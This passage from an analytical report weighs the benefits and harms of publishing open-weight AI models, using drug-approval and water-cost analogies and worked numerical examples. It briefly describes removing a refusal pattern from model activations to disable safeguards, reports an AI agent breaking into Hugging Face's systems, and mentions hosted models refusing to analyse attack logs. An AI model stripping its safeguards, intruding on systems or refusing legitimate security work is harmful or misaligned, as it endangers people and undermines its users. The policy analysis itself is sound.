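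Some researchers also value open models because other people can rerun a study on the same weights and check the results. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends including an open model as a baseline so that others can verify a study. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) tells peer reviewers to reject papers that rely on closed models without justifying it. Both papers make arguments about good method. Measuring the benefit would require comparing how often other laboratories can reproduce results from open and closed models. Some open-weight models also come without their training data, so researchers can't check whether a model was trained on the test questions. By 2025, models that disclosed their training data accounted for only 39 percent of the downloads Longpre and colleagues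 studied, down from 79.3 percent in 2022.

### Benefits that usage data miss

Outside researchers need a model's weights to study its inner workings in full. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found that their refusals depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. When they removed the pattern, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. The discovery showed how fragile this safeguard was and also gave everyone a way to remove it with little computing power. Such work is strong evidence that open weights make some research possible. It is harder to show how much each new release adds, because researchers can do much of this work on older open models.

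People who have downloaded an open model can keep using it if its supplier stops offering it. Customers of Fable and Mythos had no copies to fall back on when Anthropic shut the models down for several weeks in 2026. People who rent access to an open model have some protection too, since other companies may offer the same model. Nagle and Yue counted 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 but only two offering GPT-5. None of these studies estimates how much such interruptions cost, or how many organisations keep an open model in reserve. Users still depend on the developer for new versions.

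The claim that open-weight models protect privacy rests mainly on argument rather than measurement. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers does not have to send patients' records to another company, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists control over data storage as an advantage for researchers. But running a model privately does not guarantee that the data stay private. The servers that Xu and colleagues found were open to anyone. Among those running versions of Ollama that predated the fix for a known security flaw, at most 2.9 percent had upgraded by the end of the study, although many had disappeared from the internet. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare how often data leak from privately run models and from hosted ones.

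The evidence on competition is better. Any company with enough computing power can host an open model, so hosts have to compete on price. Nagle and Yue found that open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper. The correlation was weak (−0.23), but the price gap between open and closed models was large. They also think that cheap open models hold down the prices of closed ones, which is plausible but which they did not test. If so, open models would benefit even people who never use them.

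Nobody can measure the value of uses that don't exist yet. The nearest evidence is how often users adapt the models they have. In Trišović and colleagues' data, scientists retrained or otherwise customised the model in 40 percent of cases when it was open and in 18 percent when it was closed. Some drugs also prove useful in ways discovered late, as thalidomide did for myeloma, but the FDA credited it with that benefit only once there was evidence. People can also adapt models to cause new harms, so a reviewer who credits a model with unknown benefits has to allow for unknown harms as well.

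### Whether a usage profile could be the anchor

A regulator could combine these data into a profile of how people use open models and judge the next release against it. The profile would have to come from earlier models, because data on the new model's use would not exist until after its release. This would work best if the new model did the same tasks a little better or more cheaply. The decision would matter most if the model could do something new, but the profile would then be a poor guide.

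Usage profiles also go out of date quickly. Across all models on OpenRouter, open and closed, programming grew from about 11 percent of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50 percent late that year. A regulator who relied on the earlier figure would have treated programming as a minor use, though it soon became the main one.

The most common uses may not matter most to the benefit-risk verdict. A cyberattack on a hospital, for example, might take fewer tokens than an evening of roleplay. Even a perfect usage profile would show what people do with a model but not whether it helps them. A regulator could use the profile to choose which uses to study, and in whom, but would still need the studies, just as the FDA would need trials before it approved trazodone for insomnia.

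A developer could obtain a profile before publishing the weights by offering the model only as a hosted service for some months. During that time it could identify the main uses and, for a few of them, compare the model with the tools people used before, for instance with schools or software firms that agreed to share their results. People planning to misuse the model would have good reason to wait for the weights, so the developer would probably learn more about the benefits of the release than about its harms.

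## How the choice of uses changes a release verdict

A regulator with good studies of several uses of a model and a rough estimate of the harm from misuse still has to combine them into one decision on release. It can get that decision wrong even if every estimate is right. The examples in this section use invented figures, in millions of dollars a year unless stated otherwise.

### Adding up the uses

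Let n₁ be the net benefit of a model's first use. This is what people gain from that use compared with the tools they would otherwise have had, minus any harm that belongs to the use itself. Let n₂ be the same for the second use, and so on up to nₖ. Let H be the shared harm from the release as a whole. The value of the release is then

V = n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ − H

If the model misleads a pupil with a wrong answer, that harm counts against tutoring. Harm from a cyberattack by a stranger who downloaded the same weights goes into H, but only the marginal risk counts, meaning the risk added by releasing the model.

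Suppose a model's benefits are $300 million a year from programming, $200 million from tutoring and $100 million from translation. Publishing its weights also creates a 2 percent chance each year of a misuse that costs $20 billion. The expected loss is 2 percent of $20 billion, or $400 million a year. Subtracting that from the $600 million in total benefits leaves a net benefit of $200 million a year.

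A reviewer might ask whether each use, taken alone, justifies the danger of publishing the weights. Programming comes out at 300 − 400 = −100, tutoring at −200 and translation at −300. The reviewer refuses all three and blocks a release that would have done more good than harm. No single use would justify the release, but the reviewer has counted the same 400 of harm three times.

Now suppose the yearly chance of the loss is 5 percent and everything else stays the same. The shared harm rises to 1,000, so the release is worth 600 − 1,000 = −400. A second reviewer, who judges each use only on its direct effects, approves every use because programmers, pupils and translators all gain and none of them causes the attack. This reviewer therefore allows a release that does more harm than good.

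The second reviewer mistakenly applies a school's reasoning to the developer's decision. Once the weights are public, one more school using the model does not make an attack more likely, so a school can rightly leave that risk out when deciding whether to use the model. But the developer is deciding whether to make the model available at all.

With these benefits, the release breaks even if the chance of the loss is 3 percent. Some people would give a rare disaster more weight than its expected loss. That would raise H and lower the break-even point, but either reviewer could still make the same mistake.

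### Dividing the shared harm

The reviewer could try to divide the shared harm among the uses. Engineers who plan dams and water systems have a similar problem when they divide the cost of a shared facility among its users. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) gives a hypothetical example of three neighbouring towns. Separate waterworks would cost them 6.5, 4.2 and 1.5 million dollars, or 12.2 million in total, while a joint one would cost 10.6 million. If they divided that cost by population, the largest town would pay about 7.1 million. That is more than its own waterworks would cost, so it might leave the joint project even though the project saves money overall.

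Dividing the shared harm equally can go wrong in much the same way. At a 2 percent chance of the loss, each of the model's three uses would be assigned about 133 of the harm. Programming and tutoring would pass, but translation, with a benefit of 100, would fail by about 33. Ruling out translation would lose that benefit without preventing any misuse.

Dividing the harm in proportion to benefit avoids this. Programming's share is 200 of the 400, tutoring's is 133 and translation's is 67, and all three pass. As long as every use has a positive net benefit, they all pass when V is positive and all fail when V is negative. But the reviewer needs to know the total benefit and the shared harm to calculate the shares, and could just subtract the harm from the benefit instead.

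American reservoir planners used a more elaborate method. They charged each user the cost that the project would save if that user left, then divided the remaining cost according to the remaining benefits. If a model's weights are published, removing any one legitimate use would prevent roughly none of the harm, so this method would leave nearly all the harm to be divided. Young and colleagues found that under this method a user could pay less when the project's total cost rose. They concluded that no method was best in every case, and noted that some earlier writers thought no way of dividing joint costs could be justified economically. Towns that share a waterworks have to divide its cost because somebody must pay it, but a regulator deciding on a release can subtract the total harm once from the combined benefits of all the uses.

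If the regulator gives each use a separate verdict, the result can also depend on how it defines a use. At a 2 percent chance of the loss, programming and tutoring both fail if the regulator counts the full 400 against each. If it combines them into one use, "skilled work and education", they pass by 100. Drug reviewers have some reason, based on the disease, to define an indication one way rather than another, but a developer could describe the same model as having three uses or thirty.

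A regulator also cannot assume that people who reach separate verdicts will add up the consequences afterwards. In psychology and economics, narrow bracketing means making each choice in isolation, and broad bracketing means considering the choices together. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) reviewed research on many kinds of decision and found that people often fail to bracket broadly even when they could. *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) tested this with experiments on investing, sharing money and shopping. Depending on the experiment, 40 to 43 percent of subjects made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and 0 to 16 percent with broad bracketing. Unlike these subjects, regulators have staff and time to add up the consequences, but an agency that assigns each use to a different office might well make the same mistake.

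### Why separate verdicts usually work for drugs

Drug regulators rarely face this problem, because most side effects occur in the patients who take the drug. When bevacizumab caused a stroke in a woman with breast cancer, the harm counted against the breast cancer indication. Strokes and survival gains in patients who took the drug for colorectal cancer counted toward that indication instead. H is close to zero because reviewers can assign nearly all the harm to one indication or another.

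Suppose a drug has three possible indications with net benefits of 50, 20 and −30. A regulator that had to accept or reject the drug as a whole would accept it, for a total of 40. A regulator that judged each indication separately would get 70, because it could reject the third without losing the first two. The FDA could remove bevacizumab's breast cancer indication without changing the drug's other approvals. MPR News' *FDA revokes approval of Avastin for breast cancer* (2011) noted that insurers might not pay for the drug in breast cancer, so the decision probably reduced that use.

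A developer cannot publish a model's weights for tutoring alone. If the model's uses had net benefits of 50, 20 and −30, publishing the weights would bring all three, for a total of 40 minus any shared harm. The developer could not get 70 by publishing them for only the first two uses.

Opioids are a partial exception among drugs, because tablets prescribed for different kinds of pain can reach the same people. But the supply available for misuse depends on how many tablets doctors prescribe. If one indication accounts for a third of the tablets, a regulator could attribute roughly a third of the harm from diversion to it, and might reduce that harm by dropping the indication. One download of a model's weights can supply any number of misusers, so the number of schools or translators using the model doesn't show how to divide the harm among those uses.

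A hosted model is more like an ordinary drug, because the company running it can block some uses and permit others. Separate verdicts for each use could then improve the result, as they do for the drug with three indications. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reaches a related conclusion with an economic model in which several sectors adopt a new technology that might cause damage. When companies do not bear all the cost of that damage, a rule that treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough to produce the best outcome. But regulators can use different rules for different sectors only if they can control adoption in each one.

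### What waiting is worth

The analysis so far assumes that the developer accepts or rejects the release once, on fixed estimates, but the developer could also wait and learn more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses this choice for developing natural land. If a decision is irreversible and its consequences may become clearer later, waiting can be better than going ahead now, even if going ahead is expected to do more good than harm.

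The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the argument for waiting with a government that could clear a forest for farming. It knows the value of the farmland but not of the forest. If it waits to find out, clearing the forest will be worth 140, while keeping it will be worth 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be worth little. A government that waits can choose the better option in either case, but one that has already cleared the forest cannot restore it. Similarly, a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

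Suppose a model would bring benefits of 600 a year for two years. Its shared harm will be either 200 or 900 a year, with equal odds, and everyone will learn which after the first year. The average harm is 550, so the expected gain is 50 a year.

| Decision | Year one | Year two if the harm is 200 | Year two if the harm is 900 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no recall | +50 | +400 | −300 | 100 |
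| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | +400 | 0 | 200 |
| Publish now, with the power to recall | +50 | +400 | 0 | 250 |

A regulator that asked only whether the release had a positive expected value would approve it, for an expected gain of 100. Waiting is worth twice as much, because the developer then publishes only if the harm turns out to be low. Publishing with the ability to recall the model would be better still, but published weights cannot be recalled.

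*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two ways economists measure the advantage of waiting. Quasi-option value is what the information is worth to someone who has waited. Here it is 150, because waiting is worth 200 with the information and 50 without it. The option value used in finance is the net gain from waiting over acting now. Here it is 100, which is the 150 minus the first year's expected gain of 50 that the developer gives up by waiting.

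The example assumes that the developer would learn as much from a year of waiting as from a year of release. If the developer learned nothing by waiting, it would face the same uncertainty a year later with only one year of benefits left. Waiting would then be worth 50, compared with 100 for publishing at once. Waiting would be the better choice only if the chance of learning the true level of harm during that year were above one in three.

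Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, contrasts "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harms before anyone adopts a technology, with learning by doing, in which harms appear only through use. In his model of learning by doing, the chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the rate of adoption. If society can reverse adoption, this is a reason to adopt faster. It can be worth adopting a technology that is expected to do net harm at first, because society can stop if the harm appears and continue if it does not.

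If adoption is irreversible, a regulator who expects the technology to be beneficial should hold back somewhat, while one who expects net harm may still want a little early adoption to learn from. A developer can limit early adoption by hosting the model for a limited number of customers, but not by publishing a few copies of the weights, since one copy can spread to everyone.

In the two-year example, hosting the model first would be worth the full 250 if it brought the same benefits as publication and the company learned as much from it. It would probably bring fewer benefits, because some users need the weights, and the company would probably learn less about misuse, because some misusers would wait for them. Learning also takes time. Commey (2026) records in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing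 it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after it began hosting the model. A company might find some faults in eleven days, but it could hardly measure the effect on pupils' results or learn much about misuse.

Waiting can also cause harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of a government that delays climate policy to learn more, which may allow irreversible warming in the meantime. Commey makes a similar argument about defence against cyberattacks. A well-funded attacker may be able to steal a model, copy its abilities through a hosted service or use a foreign one, while a small organisation defending itself may have none of these options. Withholding the weights would then delay the defender more than the attacker.

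Some developers try to deal with this by giving selected defenders early access. Suppose defenders take two years on average to put protection in place, and attackers take three months on average to get a comparable model elsewhere. Under Commey's assumptions, a one-year head start gives a defender only about an 11 percent chance of being protected before the attackers are ready. A longer head start would barely help, because most attackers would already have a substitute.

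A developer may also gain or lose from waiting in ways that society does not. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models a company that can open its model irreversibly or keep it closed and decide again later. While the model stays closed, the company earns money by selling access, so it may wait longer than is best for everyone else. Another company may publish too early because wide adoption of its model would weaken a competitor, while the harm from misuse would fall on other people.

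### Who chooses the uses

Advocates and opponents of a release can reach opposite verdicts from accurate figures by counting different uses. At a 2 percent chance of the loss, the release is worth +200, but an opponent who leaves out programming gets −100. At a 5 percent chance, it is worth −400, but an advocate who adds a fourth use worth 500 gets +100. If the fourth use is real, the advocate is right to include it. But advocates who look only for benefits, and opponents who look only for misuses, will tend to find more of what they look for.

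Published discussions of open models often start from either the benefits or the harms. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that risk management should begin by recognising the substantial benefits of openness, which it sorts into four broad categories similar to the benefits Kapoor and colleagues listed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives more specific examples, such as the benefit to people in poorer regions who could not afford to train their own model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) acknowledges clear benefits but concentrates on dangers, such as an expert-level virology model that could help unskilled people make biological weapons. Each example is relevant to a verdict, but none of these lists can be added up as it stands, because the benefits are mostly general and the harms are specific.

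*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes open models as a key driver of fake sexual images of real people, including children, but says that this does not make open-weight models harmful on balance. It also cites their value for safety research and for preventing a concentration of power. Its conclusion about overall harm is the right one to draw from evidence about one misuse, though it does not establish that the benefits outweigh the harms.

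A reviewer could reduce this bias by asking supporters and opponents to propose uses and misuses before anyone sees the test results, and applying the same standard of evidence to both. The reviewer could also state how large an omission would change the verdict. At a 2 percent chance of the loss, for example, opponents would need to identify additional harm of more than 200 a year.

### Uses nobody has thought of

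Even a fair list will leave out uses nobody has discovered. An incident in July 2026 suggests how easily a reviewer might miss one. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to an internal research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards. According to Commey, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial hosted models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model they ran on their own servers. Nobody compared the two approaches under the same conditions, so the open model's value in this case is unknown. But few people estimating its benefits in advance would have listed investigating an attack by another company's AI.

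Unknown uses can also be harmful. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that improvements made after release can give a model abilities well beyond those testers found. The same improvements could make it better at tutoring or translation, so there is no general reason to assume that unknown uses will be good or bad on balance.

A reviewer might set the expected value of a model's unknown uses at zero. That would be reasonable if the developer could reverse the release, but the range of possible outcomes matters when it can't. Suppose a model's known uses and harms come to +200 a year, and its unknown uses will turn out to be worth either +500 or −500 a year, with equal odds. Publishing without knowing which is worth 200 a year on average. A developer who knew the answer first would publish only in the good case, when the total is +700, and would average 350 a year.

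If waiting a year would reveal what people will do with a model, waiting is worth 350 over two years and publishing at once is worth 400. Over three years, waiting is worth 700 and publishing at once is worth 600. The longer a model will remain in use, the more it can be worth waiting.

People often discover new uses only by having the model. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce ignorance. A developer can learn something about unknown uses from hosted access and from similar models already public. But it will learn less about uses that require the weights, or about abilities that no earlier model had.

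Drug regulators can wait for evidence before adding an indication, so they do not have to judge every use in advance. The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, in effect permits every future use on the day it publishes the model.

### The case for judging one use at a time

Defenders of use-by-use review can accept this arithmetic and still distrust the total. Researchers can repeat a trial of one use, but to get a total, a reviewer has to weigh test scores, software faults and the risk of a disaster on a common scale. Small changes in those weights may reverse the verdict.

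Commey's own calculations support this worry. They compare four policies: keeping a model under the developer's control, giving selected defenders early access before publication, publishing with default safeguards, and publishing with few restrictions. Each policy's value is its benefits minus its harms over time, minus a one-time loss because nobody can recall published weights. Commey calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

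Keeping the model under control was best in 18.3 percent of the combinations. That share fell to 7.7 percent when Commey narrowed the input ranges and rose to 32.3 percent when he widened them. It also varied with the assumed benefits, from 31.5 percent in the lowest quarter of their range to 6.5 percent in the highest. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. He lists six quantities the calculation needs that nobody has measured, including how long capable attackers would take to find a substitute and how much harm would come from people who could attack only because the weights were public.

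Someone could therefore get the verdict they wanted by choosing suitable ranges, and an honest analyst might choose such ranges by accident. Asking experts for estimates might not solve this problem. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) took the estimates for its model of release decisions from a panel of language models, then varied them at random to see whether the best decision changed. This test can show how much disagreement within the panel matters, but it cannot detect an error that the whole panel shares.

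Narrow judgments also have a more general justification. Read and colleagues found that people generally do better when they consider their choices together, but argued that considering fewer choices at a time leads to better decisions in some situations. Young and colleagues observed that water planners sometimes prefer a crude measure of benefit, such as population, because users are less likely to dispute it. A regulator might reasonably prefer three sound studies to one large total that people don't believe.

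A regulator that declines to add up the benefits and harms across a model's uses still has to allow or block the release. If it allows the release because three uses passed their trials, it in effect assumes that the shared harm is smaller than their combined benefit. If it blocks the release because no single use justifies the danger, it assumes that the other uses do not matter. The regulator would do better to state its assumption openly, even as a rough range.

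### When each method misleads less

A reviewer does not always need a precise total. The three uses worth 300, 200 and 100 give different results depending on the chance of the 20-billion-dollar loss:

| Yearly chance of the loss | Shared harm | Programming alone, minus all the shared harm | All three uses, minus the shared harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | +100 | +400 |
| 2% | 400 | −100 | +200 |
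| 5% | 1,000 | −700 | −400 |

At a 1 percent chance, the benefit from programming alone exceeds the shared harm. A reviewer could approve the release with one good study of programming and a reliable upper bound on misuse, as long as the other uses together caused no more than 100 in net harm. Use-by-use review works well here because each study can be narrow and the reviewer never has to value everything the model does. It also works well for hosted models when the company can block a harmful use and keep the others available.

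When the danger is between 1.5 and 3 percent, no single use has enough benefit to outweigh the harm, but the three uses together do. The benefits therefore have to be added up, and a reviewer who required one use to justify the release would wrongly block it. Above 3 percent, even the combined benefits are too small, and the release would be wrongly approved by a reviewer who looked only at direct effects. For an open release in either range, a rough total is less misleading than a separate verdict on each use, as long as the estimates are good enough to show whether the danger is above or below 3 percent.

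If the estimates are not precise enough, a reviewer cannot reach a verdict from the total but can use it to find the estimate that matters most. A reviewer who could not tell a 2 percent chance of misuse from a 5 percent chance would learn more from another study of misuse than from a fourth trial of tutoring. If that study could be finished within a year, the reviewer could compare its expected value with the benefits people would lose while the developer waited.
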